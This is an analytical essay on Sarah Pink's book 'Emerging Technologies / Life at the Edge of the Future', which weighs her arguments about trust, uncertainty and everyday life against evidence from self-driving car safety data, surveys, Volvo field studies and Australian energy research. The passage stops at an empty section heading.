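# Sarah Pink's "Emerging Technologies / Life at the Edge of the Future" (2022)

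## The book, its author and its questions

*Emerging Technologies / Life at the Edge of the Future* (2022) is a book by the design anthropologist Sarah Pink about how people will live with technologies still in development, such as self-driving cars and automated homes. Companies and governments tend to present these technologies as a force that will reshape society and solve its problems. Pink contrasts this view with everyday commuting, work and housekeeping, and asks how people could move into an uncertain future with trust and hope instead of anxiety.

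### Sarah Pink

Pink studied anthropology at the University of Kent and visual anthropology at Manchester, according to Monash University's *Professor Sarah Pink*. She told the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia that her doctoral research was about women and bullfighting in Spain. She has made documentary films throughout her career. In *Meet the Author*, a Q&A on her publisher's website, she calls her film training at Manchester the most important single influence on her career. She explains that a camera lets the people she studies show her an experience as well as talk about it.

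Pink came to study the future gradually, as she told Tamira Snell, a futurist at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, in *The Future is Mundane*. From about 2005 she studied the Slow City movement, an international network of towns that promote a calmer way of life. She noticed that the towns that joined were writing or performing themselves into a possible future. Around 2010 she began a project with designers, who make things that do not exist yet, and working with them interested her in uncertainty. She began to use uncertainty to get people thinking about what else might happen, whereas governments and organisations usually want to reduce it. She then researched self-driving cars and the future of cities.

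Pink has done nearly all of this work outside anthropology's institutions, and she told an interviewer for Response-ability that she has never worked in an anthropology department. She previously directed the Digital Ethnography Research Centre, which is part of the school of media and communication at RMIT, an Australian university. In 2018 she moved to Monash University in Melbourne, where she still works, and founded the Emerging Technologies Research Lab. The lab is split equally between the faculties of design and information technology. It has grown from six members to more than thirty, including anthropologists, sociologists and designers.

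In *Futures Anthropology, Foresight and the Polycrisis*, a 2025 podcast from the Centre for Sociodigital Futures in Bristol, Pink said that the lab's whole purpose is to complicate or criticise the dominant stories about emerging technologies. The lab's name could mislead people about this. The book has the same aim, and half of its title is the lab's name.

### What design anthropologists do

Anthropologists have traditionally studied how people live now or lived in the past, mostly by spending long periods among them and writing up what they saw. Design anthropologists study how people live in order to help shape what is designed next, often working with designers and companies. The essay collection *Design Anthropology* (2013) describes this change as a move from observation and interpretation to collaboration, intervention and co-creation.

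In *Scaffolding Possible Futures* (2014), Rachel Charlotte Smith and Ton Otto, anthropologists at Aarhus University, use two ideas to explain what that involves. "Emergence" means that social life is always taking shape, so a researcher never has a finished object to describe. "Intervention" means that the researcher deliberately starts something and learns from what follows.

Their example is Digital Natives, an 18-month project that ran between 2009 and 2011 and ended in a museum exhibition. It started from the well-known claim that people who grew up with digital media form a distinct generation that thinks differently. Smith brought together teenagers aged 15 to 19, interaction designers and museum curators. None of the teenagers immediately identified with the label "digital native". A conventional study might have ended with that finding, but Smith had the teenagers and designers build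 five interactive installations together. In one, visitors browsed photographs and other digital material from seven teenagers' lives and made their own connections between the pieces. After the exhibition opened and school classes, friends, older visitors and the press responded to it, the teenagers came to see themselves as a group and, for a while, called themselves digital natives.

So the research changed what it was studying. Smith and Otto accept this openly, and hold that knowledge made this way is no less real than any other representation of a culture. An exhibition like theirs can show that young people's relations with technology are more varied than a slogan allows, and it can turn up possibilities nobody had thought of, but it cannot provide a forecast, such as how many teenagers will visit a museum in ten years. The same limit applies to much of the work Pink draws on.

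Pink applies the idea of emergence to daily life. In *Trust, Ethics and Automation* (2022), an open-access chapter, she cites later work by Smith and Otto for the view that the everyday world is "ongoingly emergent". Circumstances keep shifting, and people develop routines and improvise as they go. On this view, a technology is still incomplete when it leaves the factory. What a heating system or car becomes depends partly on how its owners use it, and they often use it in ways its makers never planned for.

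### Techno-solutionism

Pink argues against what she calls techno-solutionism, the assumption that technology-driven change will solve social and individual problems. In *Trust, Ethics and Automation* she calls such narratives deeply flawed, and the first critic she names is the writer Evgeny Morozov, whose book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) popularized the term.

Morozov had written most of his book using the phrase "silicon mentality" when he came across the word "solutionism" while reading about architecture and urban planning on a plane. He told this to the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism* (2013), an interview that also quotes his definition. Solutionists, he writes, recast complicated matters such as politics, public health and education as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions".

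His examples come from everyday life. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in April 2013, he described BinCam, a kitchen bin that designers in Britain and Germany had built with a smartphone in its lid. When the owner shuts the lid, the phone photographs what has just gone in. Paid online workers judge from the picture whether the owner has recycled correctly. The picture and their verdict then appear on the owner's Facebook page, where households compete for points.

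Morozov objected that such a bin gets people to recycle in order to win, when they used to do it because they thought it was right. Someone who has learned to recycle for points may walk past litter on the pavement because picking it up earns none. Morozov did not deny that the bin might raise recycling rates, but he worried that it may also weaken the sense of citizenship that other good behaviour depends on. He offered no measurements for this, so it is a plausible worry rather than a finding.

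Morozov's second complaint, more serious for policy, was that apps help people optimise their behaviour within the current system when the goal should be to reform the system. Google, for example, had an app that counted how far its users walked each month and told them how they were doing. An app of this kind treats inactivity as a fault in the individual, but some people do not walk because they have no pavements and nowhere to walk to except a shopping mall and a highway, which an app cannot change. He made the same point about large data sets. Knowing that people who walk less tend to weigh more is enough to design a nudge, but anyone who wants reform has to know why they walk less.

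Morozov did not oppose technology as such. According to his publisher's description of *To Save Everything, Click Here*, he proposes that technology can be a force for improvement so long as people keep solutionism in check. Powell (2013), reviewing the book for the London School of Economics, thought that he had not developed his critique much beyond the superficial point that "it's not all about the internet".

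Schüll's objection bears more directly on Pink. Morozov had scathingly accused the Quantified Self movement, whose members record things like their sleep, steps and moods, of reducing life to numbers. Schüll had spent a lot of time with members and found them playful, full of doubt about their own figures and fond of telling stories with them. She suggested that Morozov had set up straw men by relying on press reports. He replied that he had worked from the movement's manifestos and had no intention of spending time with its members, though doing so would probably have given him a subtler account. He had ended his book with a call for small-scale studies of everyday life, but when Schüll asked if he would carry one out, he said somebody else would have to.

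Pink does the kind of research Morozov called for, and some of her earlier work was about self-tracking and personal data. She shares his diagnosis, but she observes what people do with devices, while he mostly read what their promoters wrote. For remedies, Morozov looks to industry regulation and better streets, while Pink starts from people's experience and improvisation. Her approach can show why a promised solution fails in someone's kitchen, but it cannot by itself settle who should pay for better streets.

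### Three questions, three narratives

Pink organises *Emerging Technologies / Life at the Edge of the Future* around three questions, set out in the publisher's abstract. How are emerging technologies implicated in the places where people live their everyday lives? What place do these technologies have in a world in crisis? How might people better imagine and shape futures that are ethical, equitable and responsible? Researchers can make considerable progress on the first two through observation, but observation alone cannot settle the third because it concerns what ought to happen. This is one reason design anthropology, which allows researchers to intervene, suits the project better than older anthropology would.

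The book's eleven chapters have very plain titles. The first and last take theirs from the two halves of the book's title, and the nine between them fall into three groups, called "narratives" in the abstract.

| Chapters | Narrative |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging Technologies | (opening) |
| 2. Futures; 3. Trust; 4. Hope | "Emergence" |
| 5. Data; 6. Air; 7. Energy | "Worlds" |
| 8. Home; 9. Work; 10. Mobilities | "Technologies" |
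| 11. Life at the Edge | (closing) |

"Emergence" provides the book's concepts. A slightly different summary, in the library catalogue of Auckland University of Technology, lists the book's subjects in pairs: futures and uncertainty, trust and anxiety, hope and desire. The pairs show that Pink treats trust and hope as feelings, alongside related and opposing ones. Many engineers, by contrast, treat trust as a score that a product earns from its users. In the Centre for Sociodigital Futures podcast, Pink describes trust and hope as ways of thinking about how people move forward when they cannot know what comes next.

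In "Worlds" the book turns to the data, air and energy that surround people and their devices. Air is an unfamiliar subject in writing about technology, unlike data and energy, but it fits a book that takes environmental crisis as part of its starting point. Pink was working on energy at the time, with a post at the Monash Energy Institute and a documentary, *Digital Energy Futures*, that came out in the same year as the book. She told Snell that the research project of the same name explores how demand for energy might change as digital technologies change daily life. Forecasters who look only at the efficiency of appliances would miss such changes.

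The third narrative, "Technologies", covers the areas where the industry's promises are most specific. Pink said in the podcast that she wanted to see how technology-centred visions played out in mobilities, homes and work, and what happened to them when she set them beside daily experience. She describes mobility as mostly commuting, and home as what a person does on getting up and before going to bed. She remarked that people want these activities to go as expected rather than to feel utopian, and a vision of 2050 has to meet the same expectation.

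### The slash in the title

Pink put a slash in the title because, as she told the Centre for Sociodigital Futures, she "couldn't really decide which should be the subtitle". The Auckland library record replaces the slash with a colon, which makes "life at the edge of the future" the subtitle.

Pink uses "emerging technologies" to refer to the dominant visions, in which the technology comes first. "Life at the edge of the future" refers to the continual moment in which people step out of what they are living through now and into whatever is next. She wanted to know how the second complicates the first. Replacing the slash in the title with a colon makes the second phrase an explanation of the first. Everyday life then becomes secondary to the technology, which is the order of importance she was trying to get away from.

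### A synthesis and a proposal

Pink thinks of her research in cycles of about five years, and she wrote the book at the end of one. In the podcast she first described it as closing off her focus on emerging technologies, then corrected herself and said it was more about opening that focus out. One endorser on the publisher's page refers to 20 years of research behind it. The bookseller Readings promotes the book as consolidating a wide range of interdisciplinary work on futures, written with students in mind, and accompanied by video stories. The book has 176 pages, and its chapters average about sixteen pages each. That leaves room for an argument and some cases, but readers who want the full fieldwork will probably have to go to Pink's articles.

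The abstract also presents *Emerging Technologies / Life at the Edge of the Future* as an approach to thinking and practice for the first half of this century, and "not simply a critical study". Pink's favourite verb, "complicate", gives an idea of the practice. In the 2025 podcast she described a project in Australia with specialists in transition management, who draw up pathways to targets such as net zero emissions by 2050. She brings them research on how people live, which makes the pathways harder to draw, but she does not tell them that their pathways are wrong. She said she hopes both sides will start to think differently as a result, and added that social scientists may not be absolutely right either.

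## The promise of technological solutions, and Pink's objections

### From ethical design to social benefit

The simplest argument for self-driving cars is that software doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, as human drivers do. But if people are too afraid to ride in these cars, human drivers will go on causing injuries that a safer car would have avoided. The people who build and regulate the cars have good reason, then, to care about public trust. Earning that trust through ethical and open design is also more honest than seeking it through advertising.

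In *Trust, Ethics and Automation*, Pink reconstructs this reasoning as a causal chain:

1. Engineers build human ethics into a technology and make its workings transparent.
2. People see that the technology is ethical, and trust it.
3. Because they trust it, they adopt it and use it as its makers intended.
4. Society gains safety, efficiency and lower emissions.

Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, comes closest to stating the whole chain. According to its website, artificial intelligence could raise productivity, create industries and make services more inclusive, but Australia will need citizens to trust it first. One way to win that trust, according to Data61, is to design AI in line with ethical and inclusive values. IBM concentrated on the early steps. The 30 AI scientists and "leading thinkers" it spoke to said that building trust would mean giving AI a sense of morality,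 running it transparently and educating people about the opportunities. The Australia and New Zealand Driverless Vehicle Initiative (ADVI) described the final step, in which driverless vehicles make driving easier and safer, give more people mobility, and reduce emissions and congestion.

Pink's most detailed example is a proposal for charging electric cars, which Wolfgang Ketter published through the World Economic Forum in 2019. Electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, but they strain the grid if too many owners charge at once. Ketter asked readers to imagine that every charger could accept outside control if its owner agreed. A machine-learning assistant would learn the owner's preferences, follow electricity prices in real time and offer choices about when to charge. Grid operators would get more flexible demand, and owners would keep control over their charging.

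### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

When Pink published the chapter, driverless taxis were running in very few places. Through June 2026, cars from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

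Waymo made this comparison itself. It raised the human figure to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars still had about three-quarters fewer injury crashes. The human figure also leaves out freeways, so the comparison cannot show whether Waymo drives better than people there.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently checked Waymo's crash rate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly the company's own figure. Waymo's overall crash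 rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not repeat the calculation for other companies because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, so these results are weak evidence about self-driving cars in general.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded that people should judge such cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. In November 2026, a viral video showed a Waymo car trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic near San Francisco. The day before, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on another freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways,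 calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

In *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), Waymo told the Associated Press that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept operating on ordinary streets. The department had acted on similar incidents in May as well as a video, and it will keep the ban until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Adkins's rule is good for estimating a crash rate, but it would not reassure a road crew working in a closed lane.

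The crash figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets. The ban is consistent with them, but it shows that a fleet with a very good average can keep failing in one kind of situation. Neither is enough to judge whether cities are better off overall. Streetsblog, an outlet that campaigns for public transport, raised this point in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). It cited a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, which adds tens of thousands of vehicle miles a day. If that is right, the fleet could reduce injuries but worsen traffic.

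### Benefits announced in advance

Pink objects that companies and governments declare the benefits of a technology before anyone has lived with it. She calls such accounts "before-the-event" innovation narratives, adapting a phrase from the anthropologists Tim Ingold and Elizabeth Hallam, who in 2007 described innovation as an "after-the-event" concept. They meant that people identify an innovation by looking back from a finished product, and so miss the continuing process it belongs to. Promoters of self-driving cars, by contrast, declare the benefits of a product that hardly anyone has used. In Pink's view, they leave no room for uncertainty about its effects, because they also say there will soon be a way to guarantee public acceptance.

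Waymo's record partly supports this objection. ADVI promised safer driving and less congestion in the same sentence, with the same confidence. The safety promise has held up so far for one company on city streets, but early evidence goes against the congestion promise. Readers of ADVI's statement could not have told which promise to believe, so some of the uncertainty that Pink wants innovators to admit was real.

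But everyone needs predictions. A government, for example, has to decide whether to allow driverless cars before the public has lived with them. Pink's objection is strongest against the certainty of these statements and the habit of promising every benefit at once. California dealt with the uncertainty practically, by letting Waymo's cars onto the roads, monitoring them and withdrawing part of the permission when they caused problems.

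### The Moral Machine

Pink describes the usual approach to machine ethics as "extractivist". Researchers collect people's moral values, engineers put those values into a machine, and both hope that the public will trust it. Her main example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which the driver of a runaway trolley has to choose which people to hit. In IBM's version, a driver in the path of a bus can swerve left and hit a baby or swerve right and hit an elderly person. Edmond Awad and colleagues used the Moral Machine to collect 40 million decisions on such dilemmas, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories.

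If a crash is unavoidable, a self-driving car's behaviour will depend partly on choices its makers made long before. Awad and colleagues reasonably wanted to find out what the public expects of such cars, and how far those expectations differ between countries, so that people writing the rules could take them into account. An experiment on that scale is well suited to finding this out.

Pink has two objections to asking people on a website about moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. First, they answer outside any situation in which they would really face the choice, whereas she thinks people work out what is right as circumstances unfold. Second, she points out that hardly anyone will ever face such a dilemma, so it is "simply not the question" that decides whether someone will ride in a self-driving car.

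The complaint about the setting is only half convincing. A company is responsible for thousands of cars, so it has to settle some principles beforehand, while a driver can improvise. Pink compares ethics designed into machines to the approval procedures of university ethics committees, whose written codes, she says, do not match the everyday ethics of doing research. Few researchers would take that mismatch as a reason to abolish the committees.

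Events since then have strengthened her point about rarity. Besides the freeway incidents, Streetsblog lists Waymo cars that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. None of these cases required the car to choose whom to kill. They raise more ordinary questions, such as whose way the car is in and when it should yield to people doing a job. A carmaker could follow the Moral Machine's results perfectly and still get all of these questions wrong.

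### The charging assistant

Ketter's proposal is harder to fault, and Pink accepts that on the surface it respects people's need for control. But she objects that the assistant would capture too little about its owner. Ketter has it offer choices based on three preferences: cost savings, convenience and "range security", or having enough charge for the journeys ahead. Pink argues that people's priorities are often social and ethical, with care for others as her main example, and that they change over a long and uncertain life.

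Suppose a woman's father, who lives an hour's drive away, falls ill. For a few months she wants her car fully charged every evening, whatever it costs, in case he calls. Her charging assistant has learned from the previous year that she likes cheap electricity at three in the morning, so it leaves the battery half empty until then. Ketter could answer that she need only switch to range security, and the assistant will support her care for her father even though it has no category for care. That is a good answer if she remembers to switch, but the assistant could not have predicted her change in priorities from her past charging, because the reason for it was not in anything it tracked.

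This may not matter much for the grid. An operator needs many cars to shift their charging on most nights and can cope when a few owners opt out. It would have a problem if thousands of households overrode their assistants on the same evening, perhaps because a bushfire was approaching and they wanted to be able to drive relatives to safety. Pink gives no figures for how often caring for others changes when people charge. Designers should look for the problem she identifies, but her objection does not show that their plan would fail.

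As an example of engineers trying to automate trust, Pink cites a 2019 proposal by Gorenflo, Golab and Keshav to record electric-car charging on a blockchain, a shared ledger that every party can inspect. Customers would not have to trust the charging company to bill them correctly, and property owners could check that it had reimbursed them properly. Pink criticises such proposals for assuming that consumers are rational or self-interested. But that assumption seems about right when the question is whether a bill is correct.

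### Trust as a means to adoption

In all these schemes, trust matters because it gets people to use a technology. Pink had made this criticism earlier, in the abstract of her 2018 keynote *Will my self driving car kill me?*, where she described utopian visions in which the public's only role is to "accept, trust and adapt as required" so that self-driving cars can benefit society.

She argues that academic researchers have taken on the same job. Her evidence is a 2020 review, led by Kaspar Raats, of 258 empirical articles on trust in automation and autonomous vehicles, published between 1991 and 2019. Raats and his co-authors, who included Pink, found that researchers tended to rely on laboratory experiments and questionnaires, and usually assumed that trust develops between one person and one machine while they interact. The review is therefore not independent support for her argument, although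 others could check the finding about methods by repeating the count.

Raats, Lund and Brodersen (2024), in *Trust in autonomous vehicles*, still found little or no empirical research on trust in real-world settings. Their own study shows how hard it is to do such research before the technology arrives. They held online workshops in which 22 people from the outskirts of Gothenburg, Sweden, planned how they would share imaginary self-driving pods with friends and neighbours.

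A laboratory experimenter who changes only the explanation a car gives its passengers can find out whether it affects their trust, an effect that is very hard to isolate on a real journey. But a short experiment cannot show whether the effect would last through a year of school runs.

Surveys provide a rough test of whether trust follows a good safety record. In 2020 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, found that 12% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in it, while 28% were unsure. The share who would trust one was 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025, according to Valerie Puma in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. AAA interviewed a little over 1,000 drivers for the 2025 survey, and 61% were afraid of riding in such a car, down from 66% a year earlier, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). With a sample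 of that size, the 2025 level of trust was effectively the same as in 2020, although Waymo had gone from opening its public service in Phoenix to driving tens of millions of miles without a driver over those five years.

In a study from AAA's own foundation, *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned automated cars over the period. Drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, so they were not turning against automation in general.

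These results fit, but do not prove, Pink's view that trust is a feeling with many sources, which engineers cannot produce just by improving the product. Waymo operated in only a few cities, so most of the drivers in these surveys had probably never ridden in one of its cars, and they may have heard more about crashes than about crash rates. Pink thinks that online and phone surveys "rarely reveal how people truly feel", yet she draws a broad conclusion from AAA's 2020 figure, treating it as a sign that industry and policy are out of line with everyday life.

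Pink discusses a 2021 paper by Donghee Shin, who proposed that people come to trust an AI system when they find its explanations reasonable and understandable. She points out that even researchers who hope to link ethical design to trust have not yet determined how fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability affect it. She also calls the attempt to induce trust through ethical machines an "impossible quest" that wastes time and money. That is too strong, because a clear explanation or years of safe driving can influence trust even if it is a feeling that depends on circumstances.

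Waymo has also found passengers without winning over most drivers, since a taxi company can fill its cars with the minority who are willing to ride. Some drivers would be safer if they trusted automation less. IIHS notes that many already put too much trust in partial automation, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which require a person to stay alert and ready to take over at any moment.

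## Pink's alternative, and what cars, homes and data show

### Uncertainty as a resource

Pink claims that engineers cannot produce trust just by improving a product. Her own account of where trust comes from begins with uncertainty. In the Centre for Sociodigital Futures podcast, she called the future inevitably uncertain and said that for an anthropologist of the future, uncertainty is "kind of our currency". She thinks people already cope with it by improvising, adapting their routines and tools to situations they did not foresee. For example, a father whose train has stopped between stations might text a neighbour, who collects his daughter from school and gives her dinner. This unplanned arrangement may become routine by the next month.

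Pink wants to use uncertainty before anyone tries to reduce it. She told Snell that people find it very difficult to detach themselves from the dominant stories about the future. Someone asked about the home of 2050 may simply describe one from an advertisement. An unfamiliar condition, such as a summer far hotter than any they have known, gives them a different starting point.

Snell, who also works with uncertainty, warned that it almost always makes people uncomfortable. It is also harder on some people than others. The father on the train needs a neighbour he can ask, but a night-shift worker who has just moved to town may not have one. A grid operator still has to decide how much capacity to build for a 42-degree afternoon. Pink's view doesn't rule that out, since the operator could use uncertainty early on to consider a wider range of cases, then settle on a number later.

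### Ethics, trust and hope

Pink concludes that nobody can fix ethics or trust in advance, because circumstances keep changing. She uses "everyday ethics" to mean the judgements of what is right that people form and adjust in particular situations. In *Trust, Ethics and Automation* she borrows the idea that ethics are "underdetermined" from the anthropologists Cheryl Mattingly and Jason Throop. People have norms and rules, but following them never settles everything a person ought to do.

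One case is child protection in the United Kingdom. The chapter *Digital anticipation* (2022) describes how digital technology changed parts of social workers' practice there during the pandemic. Guidance written for home visits would have covered little about how much a social worker can infer from a video call, so somebody would have had to work that out on the job. Agencies still need written rules, because a child may suffer when a social worker improvises badly, and an inquiry then needs a standard for judging the decision.

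Pink treats trust in a similar way. It is anticipatory, a feeling about "what might be going to happen next", and it comes largely from familiarity and routines that have gone well before. A woman walking downstairs in her own house in the dark puts her foot where she expects the next step to be, without evaluating the staircase. Pink developed this account in an earlier article, which calls for a "sensuous" study of futures. On this account, how a driver feels about the next minute depends on the road, her memories of driving it and her opinion of the company behind the car, as well as the car itself.

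Pink says much less about hope. She doesn't define it in *Trust, Ethics and Automation*, and in the podcast she mostly mentions it alongside trust. The library catalogue pairs hope with desire and trust with anxiety, which suggests a difference. Someone who trusts feels that the next step will be all right, whereas someone who hopes wants something that may well not happen. A family can hope an experimental drug will work while having very little confidence in it.

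Reliance on a product is different from both because it is something a person does. A tired driver may rely on his car's lane-keeping even though it makes him uneasy, while his wife may feel safe with it but switch it off because she likes driving. A company that counts rides or sales is measuring reliance, and can infer trust from it only loosely.

Because Pink treats trust as a feeling, she advises designers to think about how to create the circumstances in which people can feel it. But swindlers create those circumstances too, and a pleasant voice and a smooth ride can make people feel safe in a car that is about to fail. Pink partly addresses this by saying that trusting a situation involves feeling confident of the ethical integrity around it, but people can be wrong about integrity as well. She explains how trust arises but not when a person ought to trust, and an engineer still needs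 crash rates and audits to judge that.

### Five families and a hidden driver

In 2015, designers and developers at Volvo Cars approached researchers connected to Halmstad University in Sweden to find out what people expected of self-driving cars. *Disrupting Intelligent Mobilities Systems* (Fors, Smith and colleagues, 2026) looks back on the decade of work that followed, much of it with Pink. The first project ran from 2016 to 2018, with Volvo as a full partner. Volvo's contact person, Annie Rydström, is the first author of the project's final report.

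*Human Expectations and Experiences of Autonomous Driving* (Rydström, Pink and colleagues, 2018) describes several linked studies. In one, researchers visited 15 commuters at home, filmed them getting ready and rode with them into the city. Most valued their smartphones more than their cars, and would have given up the car if they had to choose. They also used their phones to supplement the car's automated and connected features. A carmaker that puts the vehicle at the centre of the journey might not have thought to ask about phones.

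In the longest study, five families used a Volvo test car as their main car for a year and a half. Researchers came to dinner or coffee around the time the car arrived, and had the families draw their usual routes and how they arranged themselves and their things inside the car. The families expected automation to make everyday life simpler and more relaxed. They also worried about whether they could trust it, whether they would lose their driving skills, and where they would put the things they kept in their present car.

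A couple of months later the researchers rode along on the families' commutes. By then the automated functions had become part of the routine, and some drivers had learned to use the setting for distance from the vehicle ahead to make room for people trying to merge, or to keep them out. This is improvisation in Pink's sense, and a questionnaire about trust would probably have missed it. Fors and colleagues also recall that drivers felt embarrassed when the car upset the social order of traffic, and that some tried to "feel with" the car to interpret what it was doing.

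Pink writes in *Trust, Ethics and Automation* that trust in the automated features grew and declined on different stretches of road during the same journey. An invented commute, based on situations like those the families described, illustrates this. A woman drives herself through her village and switches on the automation at the motorway. She has done this for months, the car holds its speed and distance, and she relaxes. Near a junction, cars begin to push in from the right. She isn't sure whether her car will let them in, so she moves her foot to the brake and lengthens the gap. The car slows more than she would have, and the driver behind flashes his lights. Two kilometres later the road is clear and she is at ease again. If a researcher had asked her in the office car park to rate her trust from one to seven, she would have given a single number for the whole journey.

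An engineer could reply that her trust fell exactly where the car drove worst, so she seems to have judged its performance sensibly, and the remedy is better merging. Rising and falling trust is compatible with both this reading and Pink's. Cases where the car behaves identically but the driver's trust still changes would help decide between them. Pink's remarks that people invested trust in memories and objects, and that trust varied between participants, give her reading some support, but they don't separate the effects of the driver's history from those of the car's behaviour.

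Lindgren, Fors and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory experience in everyday autonomous driving*, conclude from the same five families that people adopt such cars gradually, anticipating whether they can trust the car, what its features are about to do and what the technology may become. They do this in circumstances that an experiment could not easily capture. The cars were not driverless, because Swedish law and the limits of the technology required the families to keep full responsibility and control throughout. Families who agree to live with a carmaker's prototype are also likely to be more interested in it than their neighbours are. The study is good evidence about how people learn to share the driving with a car, but much weaker evidence about how they would experience riding in a driverless one.

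The Volvo team tried to get closer to that experience with a method called Wizard of Oz, in which a hidden person operates a machine that its users believe is automatic. On a test track, participants read, ate or worked in a car that seemed fully autonomous. They trusted it and found these activities convenient. Three of the researchers titled their paper on the subject "Drivers quickly trust autonomous cars".

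This result is awkward for Pink's claim that inducing trust through the machine is an impossible quest, because one competent ride seems to have been enough to win trust. But it also fits her view that trust depends on circumstances. The participants were on a closed track, with no strangers cutting in from the right, and were guests of a large carmaker that was unlikely to let them crash. The experiment and the ethnography worked better together than either would have alone. The researchers held interviews in the participants' own cars on the way to and from the track, and on the way back the participants had new thoughts about what they might want from such a car.

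### What electricity companies assumed about homes

Electricity companies have to plan for homes that do not exist yet. Pink worked on this problem in Digital Energy Futures, an Australian project led by the digital sociologist Yolande Strengers. Its partners were the network companies Ausgrid and AusNet Services and the consumer body Energy Consumers Australia. Monash University's *Release of digital energy futures* puts the partnership at $2.3 million.

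The team began with 64 reports from the digital technology and energy industries, and later analysed 46 energy scenarios from 14 industry reports. *What does putting "consumers at the centre" of the energy transition really mean?*, a summary of the project, reports that the scenarios contained little data on how people were likely to live or respond. Yet they assumed that households would buy certain technologies, use them in certain ways and react to changes in electricity prices, and the stability of the future grid depended on those assumptions. Many scenarios that the industry called consumer-led were still mainly about technology.

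Between these two reviews, researchers studied 72 households in Victoria and New South Wales and identified 45 trends across seven areas of home life. Monash University's *The future home* lists some of the team's conclusions for forecasters. People increasingly saw caring for health and wellbeing as a moral duty, which was creating new demand for energy. They practised "digital DIY" in diverse ways. The team also expected more people to work from home, and thought people's futures were too insecure and changeable for "segmentation", the sorting of customers into stable types.

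The finding about care matters most for the industry's plans. Suppose a family cools one bedroom all afternoon for a grandmother with a heart condition. When electricity becomes expensive at five o'clock, they are more likely to pay, or to turn off something else, than to stop cooling her room. A forecaster who assumes that customers respond to prices will expect them to use less. The fieldwork therefore gives some support to Pink's complaint that the electric-car charging assistant had no place for care. It doesn't show how many such families there are, and a network company needs that number before it can decide whether they will overload a substation.

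The team also used survey data, which may be a poor guide to feelings but can show how many people own an air purifier. One of the six stages listed in Monash University's *Digital Energy Futures* used Energy Consumers Australia's survey "to quantify household trends". According to Medianet (2025), three of Pink's colleagues have since based a new survey on the trends that this project and a related one identified, and they plan to repeat it every year. Pink is a leader of another part of the same research programme, according to the acknowledgements published by RACE for 2030 (2025).

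In the final stage, the team wrote scenarios about three diverse households, with details such as a new health problem or a change in working patterns. Strengers explained in AusNet's *Final digital energy futures report helps plan low carbon future* that the scenarios were meant to update and expand the industry's own, since the energy transition will not affect everyone equally. Pink made a similar point about electric cars in ECD Online's *How will Aust households use energy in the future?*, saying that support and infrastructure would have to serve rural and urban communities evenly if the switch was to avoid creating inequalities.

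### Acting out 2050

About twenty-five years ago, Pink began asking people to show her round their homes on video and re-enact what they normally did there. More recently, she told Snell, she has tried to use these methods to study future routines. In a "pre-tour", a participant shows the researchers round the home as it might be in 2050. In a "pre-enactment", the participant acts out a routine from that year. The researchers set some of the conditions beforehand, such as the number of days above 40°C or the air quality.

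The exercise raises questions that a planner at a desk might not think of. Would someone dry laundry beside a window that is at 40 degrees? Would people move to an underground garage on the hottest days, or cover the patio? Pink also wants to know how participants would like such a life to feel. Acting out a routine probably helps with this, because someone carrying wet washing through her flat has to decide where to put it, whereas on a questionnaire she could just say she would "adapt to the heat".

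Pre-enactments are best at producing possibilities for other researchers to check, rather than forecasts. The participant knows today's appliances and prices, and someone else may own her home by 2050. She also performs the routine for people with a camera, in a room that is not 40 degrees. An engineer could calculate whether a garage stays cool enough to protect an elderly person, and researchers could survey how many households have one. The method also depends on numbers, since the hot days come from climate projections. Pink accepts this, and said in the Centre for Sociodigital Futures podcast that she does not see a fight between qualitative and quantitative research, but wants numerical pictures of the future to be accountable to the social sciences.

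### Trust in digital mess

Pink applies the same idea of trust to personal data, which people cannot see. In "Data Anxieties" (2018), she and the anthropologists Débora Lanzeni and Heather Horst argue that people find trust and hope amid disorderly digital files. *Trust, Ethics and Automation* quotes her 2018 research, which defines trust as "a sensory experience of feeling or disposition towards something". She contrasts this with a conscious decision about a particular technology.

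A man might have family photographs spread over an old laptop, two phones and a cloud account whose password he has forgotten. He couldn't say which photographs are where, but he copies his phone to a hard drive most Sundays and then stops worrying. This habit makes him feel secure, even though his files are a mess and he has no plans to tidy them. If a cloud company asked him whether he trusted its service, his answer would reveal little about why he feels secure.

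This example shows most clearly the weakness of treating trust as a feeling. The man feels calm, but the hard drive may have failed months ago and the photographs may be lost. A more anxious person would have opened a few files to check. Some anxiety is useful, at least for data, and a designer who removed it without making the backup more reliable would harm people.

### Hard requirements

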